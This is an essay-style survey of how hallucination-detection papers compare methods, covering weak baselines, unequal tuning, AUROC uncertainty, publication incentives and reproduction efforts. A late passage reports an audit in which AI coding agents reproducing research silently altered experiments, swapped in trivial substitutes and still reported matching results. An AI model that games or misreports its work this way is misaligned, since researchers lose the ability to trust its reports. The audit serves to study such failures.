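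Independent results are also mixed. Two sampling methods did best in the comparison by Ou and colleagues, but Li and colleagues found that perplexity, which is also calculated from a single answer, beat every sampling method on average in question answering. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), it is unclear whether any advanced method that works without examples reliably beats an entropy score calculated from token probabilities. A sampling method uses more computation, so it should at least beat a single-answer likelihood, though the evidence does not show that G-NLL is the best detector.

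Many influential papers lack that comparison. Aichberger and colleagues say that several include no score based on a single answer, among them the *Nature* paper on semantic entropy and the paper on semantic entropy probes. They also list SelfCheckGPT, but Manakul and colleagues did compare it with GPT-3's token probabilities. The EigenScore paper used only perplexity, the length-normalised form of sequence likelihood.

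Even when researchers include a baseline, they may change it. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) presents a way to estimate semantic entropy from fewer samples. It includes the likelihood baseline but computes it from an answer sampled at a low temperature, because the test procedure it follows has no greedy answers. The paper discloses this change, which probably has little effect, since a low-temperature answer is usually close to the greedy one. Sampling can matter more at higher temperatures. Aichberger and colleagues found that, on TriviaQA, the likelihood of a greedy answer detected errors significantly better than that of an ordinary random sample.

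### Prompted judges on long documents

Another easily underrated baseline is an LLM judge that reads the source document and decides whether it supports the answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a new benchmark, TRIVIA+. It has 3,224 answers from three language models, and people marked 1,123 of the answers as unfaithful to the source. The documents average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. The team did not introduce a detector of its own, so it had less reason to favour one.

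Its judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a hand-written prompt. The comparison methods included SelfCheckGPT, also run with Claude, and a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on labelled examples. The table gives F1 scores for finding hallucinated answers. The last row gives the F1 score of a rule that flags every answer, calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth questions | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
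|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | not tested | 0.663 |
| Flag everything | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The judge ranks first of the three detectors on TRIVIA+ but last on HaluEval, whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on request. Chen and colleagues contrast its competitive results with older findings that fine-tuned models clearly outperformed prompted judges, and suggest that better language models and a carefully written prompt explain the change. If so, beating a judge from 2023 is weak evidence that a detector would beat a current one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is itself several generations old, so a current model would probably be a stronger baseline.

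The comparison on TRIVIA+ was unequal in some respects. The team chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model on the test set to maximise their F1 scores. This favours them over the judge, which gives only yes-or-no verdicts and so has no threshold to tune, but the judge still came first. However, the team ran SelfCheckGPT with three samples, whereas its developers used twenty, and dropped the longest 16% of the fine-tuned model's training examples because they were too long to process.

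The missing training examples matter because the judge's advantage comes from long documents. On documents under 1,000 characters, SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model scored 0.739 and 0.725, slightly ahead of the judge at 0.712. On documents over 5,000 characters, the judge scored 0.621 and the other two about 0.51. The fine-tuned model might have done better on these long documents if it had been trained on similar ones.

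The ranking also depends on the measure. By AUROC, SelfCheckGPT leads on TRIVIA+ with 0.795, followed by the fine-tuned model with 0.777 and the judge with 0.766. The judge is at a disadvantage because it gives only yes-or-no verdicts, and detectors that rank answers more finely tend to get a higher AUROC. It might do better with graded scores. The results therefore show that a plain judge is competitive, but they don't show that it is the best detector.

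Someone could easily exaggerate a judge's performance by changing the labels, as a separate test shows. Chen and colleagues replaced the human labels with an LLM judge's verdicts. The F1 score of their judge with examples in its prompt rose from 0.692 to 0.929, while SelfCheckGPT's rose only from 0.675 to 0.763 and the fine-tuned model's from 0.663 to 0.708. With those labels, a detector similar to the LLM that produced them would appear far ahead.

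### Rivals run by the developers of a new method

Researchers who propose a detector usually run the competing detectors themselves. They know their own method well and have less reason to optimize the others. For example, Bera and colleagues searched 100 combinations of settings for BEACON, their classifier that combines 31 measurements, but scored most competing detectors on raw values with no training. They describe their versions of SelfCheckGPT as "proxies" for the original.

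They also compared BEACON with a neural network trained on the same measurements, which reached an AUROC of only 0.66. They attribute this partly to some inputs having overflowed to values as large as $5 \times 10^{11}$, which disrupts training. Removing such values is routine, and the paper's description of BEACON includes clipping the extremes of every measurement. The overflow can explain the low score only if the network was trained on unclipped inputs, in which case it was a poorly run baseline.

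In a test by Bera and colleagues, a classifier using four measurements scored 0.780, compared with 0.789 using all 31 and 0.595 for raw semantic entropy. (They count five model calls for the four-measurement version, although one of its measurements seems to need twenty samples.) Most of the gain over raw semantic entropy therefore comes from the four measurements and the training, including whatever the classifier learns from the mixture of datasets. This suggests that combining many signals is not essential, contrary to their conclusion. Training the same classifier on semantic entropy alone would show how much the other signals add.

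The reported leads, 0.230 over semantic entropy and 0.246 over SelfCheckGPT, were also calculated from the best run, which scored 0.8249. That run used XGBoost, whereas BEACON's classifier is LightGBM. With BEACON's average score of 0.8123, the leads are 0.217 and 0.233. The difference of 0.013 hardly matters for leads this large, but it would be more than half of a lead of 0.02.

Research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, had the same problem several years earlier. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort. They then added simple baselines, such as recommending what similar users had liked, and tried 35 settings for each. Six of the seven neural methods did not consistently outperform these baselines.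 On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five for 54% of users, compared with 42% for a neural method.

A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. According to the earlier study, the problem spreads because once a new method has beaten weak baselines, later researchers use it as their baseline. Each paper can then report progress over the last even if no new method has beaten a well-tuned simple one.

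### Tuning only one side

Almost every detector has settings, such as the layer it reads, the number of samples or the wording of a prompt. The developers of a new detector often try many settings for their own method but run older ones with default values, which may suit a different model. The choice of layer alone changed SAPLMA's accuracy on one model by seven points, so a new probe could outscore SAPLMA by that much just because its developers searched for a good layer for their probe and not for SAPLMA.

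A gain from unequal tuning can appear again on new questions. Using a separate validation set does not remove it, because the tuned detector does work better than the untuned one. The mistake is to attribute the gain to the new idea when the search for settings produced it.

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) documented the effect in metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Papers in that field had claimed large advances over four years, often more than doubling the accuracy of methods a decade old. Musgrave and colleagues found that some papers gave the new method a stronger underlying network than its rivals, and that another paper's code contained an undisclosed change worth two points on one dataset. Most papers had no validation set and chose settings by test score. When the team used the same network throughout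 and tuned every method by cross-validation, most methods performed about equally well.

Researchers can tune the metric as well as the method. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a weighted combination of error rates as its main metric, and discloses that the team raised one weight from 1 to 5 because the original appeared to produce probes that missed far too many cases. The paper also reports results with the old weight, so readers can check whether the change affects the ranking. Without such disclosure, readers cannot tell a reasonable correction from a choice that happens to favour the new method.

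### How much AUROC varies by chance

Even with strong baselines and equal tuning, one detector can come out ahead by luck, because a test set is a sample of the questions someone might ask. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to another. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used formula for AUROC in 1982. With $W$ wrong answers, $R$ right answers and an AUROC of $A$, it is

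$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (W-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (R-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{W R}},$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

$Q_1$ estimates the chance that two random wrong answers both outscore the same right answer, and $Q_2$ the chance that one wrong answer outscores two random right answers. Both are needed because AUROC uses each answer in many pairs. A test with 250 wrong and 250 right answers has 62,500 pairs, and one unusual answer affects 250 of them.

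For an AUROC of 0.75 on such a test, $Q_1$ is 0.75/1.25 = 0.600, $Q_2$ is 1.125/1.75 = 0.643, and $A^2$ is 0.5625. The numerator is 0.1875 + 249 × 0.0375 + 249 × 0.0804, or about 29.5. Dividing by 62,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.022, so the 95% interval is about 0.71 to 0.79.

Comparing two detectors requires the standard error of the difference. If both have a standard error $s$ and their errors have a correlation $r$, it is

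$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = s\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

The correlation is usually positive because both detectors score the same answers, and an unusually easy test set helps both. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is again 0.022. A lead of 0.02 is then less than one standard error, and two equally good detectors would differ by at least that much in about 36% of such tests.

A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real lead at the usual 5% significance level needs the lead to be about 2.8 standard errors. For a lead of 0.02, the standard error has to fall to 0.0071. Since it shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, this takes about 4,600 answers instead of 500. The correlation makes a large difference:

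| Correlation between detectors | Standard error of the difference, 500 answers | Lead detectable with 80% power, 500 answers | Answers needed for a lead of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.086 | 9,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.061 | 4,600 |
| 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 1,900 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 930 |

These calculations assume equal numbers of right and wrong answers. An uneven test set needs more answers in total, because the smaller group limits the precision.

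The same arithmetic shows that luck with test questions does not explain every lead. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 questions from each of five sets and found that semantic entropy led P(True) by 0.092 on average. If half the answers were right, each separate score would have a standard error of about 0.023. Even if the six models' results on the same questions were perfectly correlated, so that testing more models added no precision, the average over the five sets would have a standard error of only about 0.010. The lead is therefore far too large to come from a lucky draw of questions, though a stronger baseline could still reduce it.

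On TRIVIA+, by contrast, the fine-tuned model's AUROC is only 0.011 above the judge's. Even if the test set had contained all 3,224 answers, each score would have a standard error of about 0.009. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, their difference would have the same standard error, so it is uncertain which detector is better.

### Testing two detectors on the same answers

Separate confidence intervals for two detectors can mislead because they ignore the correlation between the detectors' results. With 500 answers and a correlation of 0.9, a lead of 0.03 is about three standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance, even though the two intervals overlap heavily. A paired test avoids this problem by examining the difference on the same answers.

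Elizabeth DeLong and two co-authors published the standard paired test for AUROC in 1988. For each wrong answer, it finds the share of right answers that the answer outscores, once with each detector, and subtracts one share from the other. For each right answer, it does the same with the share of wrong answers that outscore it. If $S_W^2$ and $S_R^2$ are the variances of these differences among the wrong and the right answers, then

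$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{S_W^2}{W} + \frac{S_R^2}{R}}.$$

Dividing the lead by this standard error gives a test statistic, and a value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If the detectors rank nearly all the pairs the same way, the differences are close to zero and even a small lead can be significant.

The bootstrap reaches a similar result by simulation. A program draws a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates both detectors' AUROC scores on that set and records the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval for the lead. The program has to score both detectors on the same redrawn answers each time to keep the benefit of pairing.

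Either test needs care when several answers share a prompt or subject. RAGTruth has six responses to every prompt, and a difficult prompt can affect all six. In the biography test by Farquhar and colleagues, the 150 claims concern only 21 people. Treating such answers as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. The bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole prompts or people instead of single answers.

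### Picking the best of several variants

Chance becomes a larger problem if researchers try several versions of their method on the test set and report the best. Suppose ten variants have the same true AUROC of 0.75, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.022. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 0.033, above the true value. If the researchers run a baseline with the same true AUROC only once, its expected score is 0.75, so their method will appear to lead by about 0.033 on average.

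In practice, variants of one method are seldom independent. Two probes that read neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, and an easy test set raises both scores together. This shared luck does not help researchers choose between them, since it moves all the scores equally. Only the part of the error that differs between variants can make one look better. At an average correlation of $r$, the expected gain shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r}$:

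| Variants tried | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.017 |

The gain grows slowly with the number of variants. Going from ten to a hundred adds less than the first five do. This helps explain why Rathmayr and colleagues gained little by choosing among many configurations of their probe. The configurations also probably made similar errors, and some were truly better than others, so chance had less influence on which one scored highest.

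A paired test on the winning variant does not correct for this selection, because it assumes that the researchers chose the two detectors before seeing the scores. If they picked the best of ten variants using the same answers they ran the test on, the reported p-value will be too small.

### Variation beyond the test questions

More test questions reduce only one kind of chance variation. A score can also change with the random seed used to train a probe, the answers sampled from the model, the split between training and test data, and the LLM judge that marks the answers.

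In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the Gemini team trained each probe with 100 seeds and kept the best. The seed sets a probe's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The probes' confidence intervals describe how much the test error would vary if the team repeated this whole procedure. They are typically wider than the intervals for language models used as classifiers, which cover only the sampling of test items. With test sets of this size, seed selection caused more variation than the sampling of test items.

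*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two kinds of learning agent in simulated grid worlds, gives a sense of how many training runs may be necessary. To detect a true gap in the agents' final success rates with 80% power, researchers would need 3 runs for a gap of 20 percentage points, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points. Evaluating every run three more times would only reduce the 43 to 36, because most of the variation comes from training. The exact numbers do not apply to hallucination detectors, but halving the gap still requires about four times as many runs, and testing one trained probe more thoroughly still cannot replace training several.

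Sampled answers add noise even to detectors that need no training. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) used the language model LLaDA to generate 18 answers to each of 50 prompts per dataset and measured how strongly the answers agreed. An estimate from a single set of three answers differed by about 0.14 on average from the estimate based on all 18. Averaging over many sets of three reduced the difference to 0.009. Small samples thus gave estimates that were nearly right on average but unreliable for any one prompt. A detector that uses three or five answers per question can therefore score differently when someone generates the answers again, even with the same model, questions and code.

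In BEACON, Bera and colleagues ran their classifier with five seeds and obtained scores of 0.794, 0.815, 0.811, 0.817 and 0.825. They attribute the spread mainly to which examples fell into the training and test sets. The lowest and highest scores differ by 0.031, and a team that ran only one split could have reported either. The abstract gives the average of 0.812 alongside an interval from 0.763 to 0.825, but that interval comes from a bootstrap of the single run that scored 0.794.

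### How studies report uncertainty

The practice varies widely among recent comparisons of detectors:

| Study | Information on chance variation |
|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | Standard errors for every method and a significance test |
| Ou and colleagues | Results with ± values |
| Bera and colleagues | Five runs and a bootstrap interval for BEACON, single scores for its rivals |
| Li and colleagues | One fixed seed and no intervals in the main table |
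| Chen and colleagues | No intervals in the tables of results |
| Janiak and colleagues | Mostly single runs |

Only two of the six studies give a measure of uncertainty for all the methods they compare. Six studies are too few to estimate a rate for the whole field. But two of those without intervals, OpenHalDet and TRIVIA+, are benchmarks that other researchers may use to choose their baselines.

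The missing intervals matter most for small differences. On Llama 3.2 3B, Li and colleagues found that detectors based on token probabilities averaged 66.47 points, ahead of those that use only text (66.07) and those that read internal states (65.91). These averages are within 0.6 points of each other and come from a single seed and data split, so a different split could easily change their order. The data still support the broader conclusion that access to internal states does not guarantee better detection, because the detectors that read internal states differ from one another by almost 19 points.

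Large test sets make some single-run results more reliable. Janiak and colleagues used at least 3,610 questions from each set, which gives an AUROC near 0.7 a standard error of about 0.009. Chance variation in the questions is therefore very unlikely to explain semantic entropy's average leads over EigenScore of more than 0.05 on both models under the LLM judge. Sampling new answers to the same questions could still shift both scores, and measuring that shift would require repeated runs.

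## How publication rewards shape what gets reported

Researchers know how a new detector compares with others before they decide whether to write a paper about it. If conferences, journals and employers reward gains, many comparisons that show no gain will stay unpublished, and the published results will make the methods look better than they are. This can happen even if every published number is correct. Nobody knows how large the effect is in hallucination detection, because unpublished experiments can't be counted, and the best measurements come from other fields.

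### Results that go unreported

The most detailed count concerns machine learning in physics. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard numerical method for solving equations of fluid flow. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed that machine learning beat the standard method and only 4 reported that it did worse.

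McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the comparisons were fair. A numerical method can give up accuracy for speed, so a fair test compares the machine-learning method with an efficient numerical method at equal accuracy or equal runtime. By these rules, 60 of the 76 articles reporting a win (79%) had a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. One network that its developers had reported as 24 times faster was 10 times slower. The articles with fair comparisons also tended to report smaller gains.

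To find out whether researchers leave out unfavourable results, McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 further articles on a type of network that specialists know to be slower than standard methods. Only 8% of these gave the relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 winning articles. Selection explains some of this gap, because the 76 articles had to compare speeds to enter the review and the 60 did not. Only seven of the 60 reported relative speed anywhere, and five of those seven put it in the abstract, which is close to the 80% in the other group. The 53 articles that did not report it are more telling, though some may have omitted it because speed was not the purpose of the work.

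Psychology allows a more direct comparison. In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan and promises to publish the study whatever the result. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 96% of 152 standard psychology papers had positive results, but only 44% of 71 registered reports did. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, so guaranteed publication may not explain the whole 52-point gap. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that machine learning conferences and journals accept registered reports.

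In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, described in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021), 67% said they had reported results selectively, and 54% said they had presented a hypothesis they formed after seeing the data as if they had started with it. The paper suggests running the same survey in machine learning. The psychologists' rates are a poor substitute for that survey, because a developer of detectors is more likely to choose among datasets, baselines and correctness functions than among hypotheses.

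A false advance can also arise when every researcher behaves well. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) describes several teams that test the same promising idea. Two find that it works and publish, while eight find that it does not and leave their results unpublished. Suppose that the idea is worthless, and that each team's significance test wrongly favours it 2.5% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten teams gets a publishable win is

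$$1 - 0.975^{10} = 0.22,$$

and with forty teams it rises to 0.64. A team that picks the best of its own variants can correct for the number it tried. These teams do not know about one another, so none of them can make that correction.

### What reviewers reward

It is harder to show what reviewers want. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 28,000 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Papers were more likely to be accepted if they were clearly written and submitted early, and especially if reviewers received prompt, substantive replies. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) studied 10,405 submissions to conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Submissions that gathered new data had a 5% lower chance of acceptance. These correlations do not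 settle whether reviewers require state-of-the-art results for acceptance.

McGreivy and Hakim argue that machine learning rewards new ideas and positive results, which makes papers with weak baselines easier to publish and more likely to be cited. They add that careers in applied machine learning depend on the belief that machine learning is useful. Leaderboards may add to the pressure for positive results, since they rank methods by a single score and don't reward finding out why a method fails. An experiment could test whether reviewers favor positive results by sending them two versions of one paper that differ only in whether the new method wins.

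*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) suggests that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted a paper if the work had been less careful. For example, a paper that reports one simple idea that helps and two that do not should rate higher than a paper that gets the same gain by combining all three without testing them separately. The second paper looks more novel, but its readers cannot tell that two of the ideas do not help.

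Reviewers also rarely have the means to check a baseline. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, introduced a detector meant to work on models absent from its training data, and they ran the older detectors themselves. Two other studies had tested perplexity on the same model and question set, Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA:

| Study | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| *CHORD* | 0.655 | 0.707 |
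| OpenHalDet | 0.910 | 0.709 |
| *The Illusion of Progress*, no examples | 0.789 | 0.832 |
| *The Illusion of Progress*, five examples | 0.826 | 0.849 |

The perplexity baseline in *CHORD* is 0.13 to 0.26 below the others. The gap may have a harmless cause, such as the prompt or the treatment of refusals, which Deng and colleagues count as truthful answers. But a reviewer who read only that paper would have no reason to question the 0.655. Explaining it would require rerunning the experiment, and conference reviewers are mostly unpaid and have a few weeks.

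### Checklists and released code

Conferences have tried to improve reporting by requiring authors to fill in a checklist. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks whether a paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance, and its guidelines request error bars at least for the experiments that support the main claims. Deng and colleagues answered "Yes" and pointed to a figure from their preliminary analysis of which signals carry over between models. But the table behind their main claim, that CHORD outperforms other detectors, gives average AUROC scores without error bars. This is only one paper, but it illustrates how an author can complete the checklist without supplying the information requested.

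*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that such checklists verify intention and not execution, since someone who invented the results could fill one in just as easily. An LLM assistant at NeurIPS 2024 compared authors' checklist answers with the text of their papers but did not run any code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) cites a test in which rewriting the checklist explanations, without changing the papers, improved the assistant's verdicts.

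*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analyzed the completed checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, an NLP conference that published the forms. Of the 1,809 main-track papers, 281 (15.5%) had contradictory checklists, for example denying that they used any datasets or software and then stating that they had documented them. (The abstract gives this share as 6%, but the counts support 15.5%.) When authors answered "No" to a question that required an explanation, 44.9% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. Word count is a crude measure, since a short explanation can be sufficient. Questions about experiments had more "Yes" answers and fewer inadequate explanations than questions about ethics and risks.

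Checklists may still do some good. Magnusson and colleagues found that papers reported more about hyperparameters, validation results and summary statistics after the NLP conferences introduced checklists in 2020. Submissions with more "Yes" answers also had a higher acceptance rate, which gives authors a reason to report more, or at least to answer "Yes" more often. Other causes may have contributed to the better reporting. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of empirical papers at five conferences that provided both code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, and much of the improvement came before the checklists.

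*Paper2Code* (2025) reported a much lower figure, finding code for only 19.5% of the papers accepted at three leading conferences in 2024. The difference is at least partly because *Paper2Code* counted a paper only if its abstract linked to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, so it missed links elsewhere in the paper.

Neither figure shows how many results others could reproduce. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* estimates this by assuming that 86% of papers with code and data can be reproduced, and 33% of those with data alone. These rates come from an earlier study, so the estimate also assumes that code released in 2024 works as well as the code in that study.

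Released code does let outsiders find problems. *ReproRepo* (2026) collected 7,553 user reports of reproducibility problems on GitHub, covering 1,149 (9%) of the 12,686 papers it considered. Many of the reports concern a few popular projects. The 9% is not a failure rate, because code that nobody tries to run gets no reports.

Small rewards can also change behaviour. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* describes a journal where the share of papers with open data rose from 3% to 39% after it began printing a badge on them. This evidence comes from one journal, and sharing data does not ensure that a paper's comparisons are fair.

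### Seven detectors of generated images

Research on detecting AI-generated images has many of the same problems as research on hallucination detection. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (Duan, 2025) examined seven papers from 2023 to 2025. Five had complete, usable code, one had only training code, and one had none. For four of the seven, people who tried to reproduce the results had reported numbers that differed from those in the paper.

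Not all four cases count as failures, because discussion with the original researchers explained or solved three of them. In one case, the people rerunning the method had prepared the images differently, and their results matched the paper once they corrected this. Duan took much of the evidence from online discussions, where people are more likely to post if they run into trouble. Seven papers are also too few to estimate a rate.

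New data caused more serious problems. One detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 47% in a later study and from 99% to 50% in another. To see why this might happen, Duan retrained a different detector, whose original code was available. Trained on images from one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it caught 97.3% of that version's images but only 16.8% of those from a later version, SDXL. The detector had learned fine-grained traces that one generator leaves in its images, and ordinary JPEG compression can erase them.

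In a second experiment, Duan deliberately created a shortcut by compressing the real images in the training set but not the artificial ones. The detector flagged every uncompressed artificial image but only 21% of them after compression, because it had learned to treat compression as a sign that an image was real. Rerunning the original code on the original data would reproduce the high score without revealing the problem.

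### Paying for reproductions

Organised programmes try to give researchers a reason to repeat other people's work. ICLR held a reproducibility challenge in 2018, which later grew into the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge with its own conference. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asks reviewers to judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims rather than how novel they are, and it awards a certificate to reproducibility studies. Researchers can publish such work in these venues, but with less prestige than at a major conference. Outlets for negative results have had mixed success. *Position* (2024) argues for publishing more negative results and mentions a regular NeurIPS workshop for them, but also an online journal that had seen little activity in recent years.

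ReproNLP, a yearly programme in which laboratories repeat published experiments, provides the clearest record of who takes part. Its 2025 edition covered human evaluations, in which people rate the output of several language systems. The organisers offered 21 papers, with detailed information from the original researchers. In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) report receiving eight reproductions of six experiments, all from partners in ReproHum, the research project behind the programme. Nobody entered the open track, where teams could repeat any study they liked. The project's funding had ended in May 2024, and Belz and colleagues expected the 2025 edition to be the last. This record is consistent with reproductions depending on dedicated funding, though one programme does not prove it.

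The results were mixed. The table shows how many of the original rankings held when every pair of systems is compared.

| What people judged | Rankings that held |
|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers | 3 of 3 |
| Informativeness of summaries | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | 6 of 6 in both reproductions |
| Overall quality of summaries | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Whether restyled sentences kept the meaning | 6 of 15 |
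| Factual errors in definitions | 1 of 3 |

The last experiment comes closest to marking a model's answers right or wrong. Each version had only two evaluators. In the original, both found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems. In the reproduction the shares were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large differences between systems had disappeared. Belz and colleagues then gave the same task to language models and, because the models ranked the systems as the original had, concluded that the reproduction was more likely to be the outlier. Language models can make the same mistakes as people, so this does not settle which result is right, but a failed reproduction is not automatically more reliable than the study it repeats.

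### Refutations and the incentives of critics

When someone finds a serious error in a paper, the major conferences offer no good way to correct the record. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track to fill this gap. They point out that conferences have no editorial board that can retract a paper after acceptance and no procedure for attaching a correction. A critique can be submitted as an ordinary paper, but its reviewers may not care about the paper it criticises, or may have worked on it.

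Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a new optimizer, a procedure for training neural networks. Its developers claimed that it improved on a widely used optimizer, which they had tuned badly. The researcher who discovered the poor tuning described it only on Twitter, explaining that the field would not value a publication about it. In another example, a published critique of a well-known paper had received 2% as many citations as the paper. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotes and personal experience, because little research exists on what happens to critiques.

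There are reasonable objections to a special track for refutations. Important critiques sometimes succeed without one. For example, a 2021 re-examination of 16 prominent reinforcement learning papers won an award. A special track could also encourage petty or hostile submissions. Refutations can be wrong too, and Schaeffer and colleagues mention one whose authors had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal would let the researchers being criticized take part in the review, which could catch such errors but would also give them a chance to defend a weak paper.

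Critics also have incentives, since a paper showing that a field's methods fail is more surprising than one showing that they work, and so probably easier to publish. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* acknowledges a conflict of interest in its call for more critical writing. Schaeffer and several co-authors have written refutations, and the team released a new one with the proposal as an example.

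Several critics of hallucination detectors were also promoting their own methods. Aichberger and colleagues criticised earlier comparisons for omitting single-answer baselines and proposed one, G-NLL, and PARALLAX introduced its own probe. Janiak and colleagues had no new method to promote, but the 45.9% drop for which their paper is best known is a worst case. The criticisms may still be correct, but this is a reason to check their numbers as carefully as those of the original papers.

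One way to limit this bias is to choose which papers to test before knowing the outcome, and to publish the successes too. ReproHum selected its experiments for suitability and balance, and the 2025 results include several that held up perfectly. The NeurIPS 2026 call for reproducibility papers also invites rigorous confirmations of earlier results.

### More papers, and agents to check them

Researchers are writing papers faster than others can check them. Schaeffer and colleagues report that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, up tenfold in less than ten years. The supply of qualified reviewers grew far more slowly, and area chairs, who assign papers to reviewers, have had more trouble finding a qualified reviewer for each paper. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that conferences accept more faulty papers as a result, but they do not measure this.

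AI makes checking cheaper. In 2026, the AI company Hugging Face and the research site AlphaXiv invited volunteers to use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, to reproduce the main claims of every paper at ICML, another leading conference. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reported the outcome after 19 days, in which 1,221 participants had examined 2,226 papers:

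| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 (11%) |

No earlier programme was nearly this large, but the figures are not estimates of how many papers are right or wrong. An automated judge assessed the results, many papers lacked the necessary materials, and $20 does not pay for a large experiment. The challenge also had a leaderboard for verified claims, which gave participants a reason to pick easy ones. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers withdrew one accusation that a paper was wrong, because the reproduction had compared runtimes in different units.

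Agents can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 30 agent runs that tried to reproduce machine learning methods and found faults in 17. Sixteen runs stopped before finishing the required experiments. Six changed the experiment without saying so, five replaced a central part of the method with something trivial, and four tested it at too small a scale to show its advantage. Some runs had several faults, and two had merely saved correct numbers under the wrong names. In one run, the text-generating part of a system failed, so the agent substituted a lookup of exact matches and still obtained matching scores. In another, a small-scale test reversed the original finding, which could have led someone to publish a false refutation.

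Yu and colleagues were presenting their own auditing tool, and its checks determined what counted as a fault, so 17 in 30 is not a general error rate. The kinds of fault they found are still relevant to detectors. For example, an agent short of computing power might train a probe on a few hundred answers instead of thousands, or draw three samples instead of ten, and report that the method does not work.

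A careful agent can also fail to reproduce a published number because the paper leaves choices open. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had agents reproduce astronomy studies and found that 11 of 13 papers in *Nature* did not fully specify how to get from the data to the result. In a separate case, they ran all 12 combinations of three choices that a paper on the Milky Way had left open. The estimates of one distance ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one of the 12 matched the published 2.7. Their own paper also leaves out details, with placeholders instead of the names of the AI models and the number of runs.

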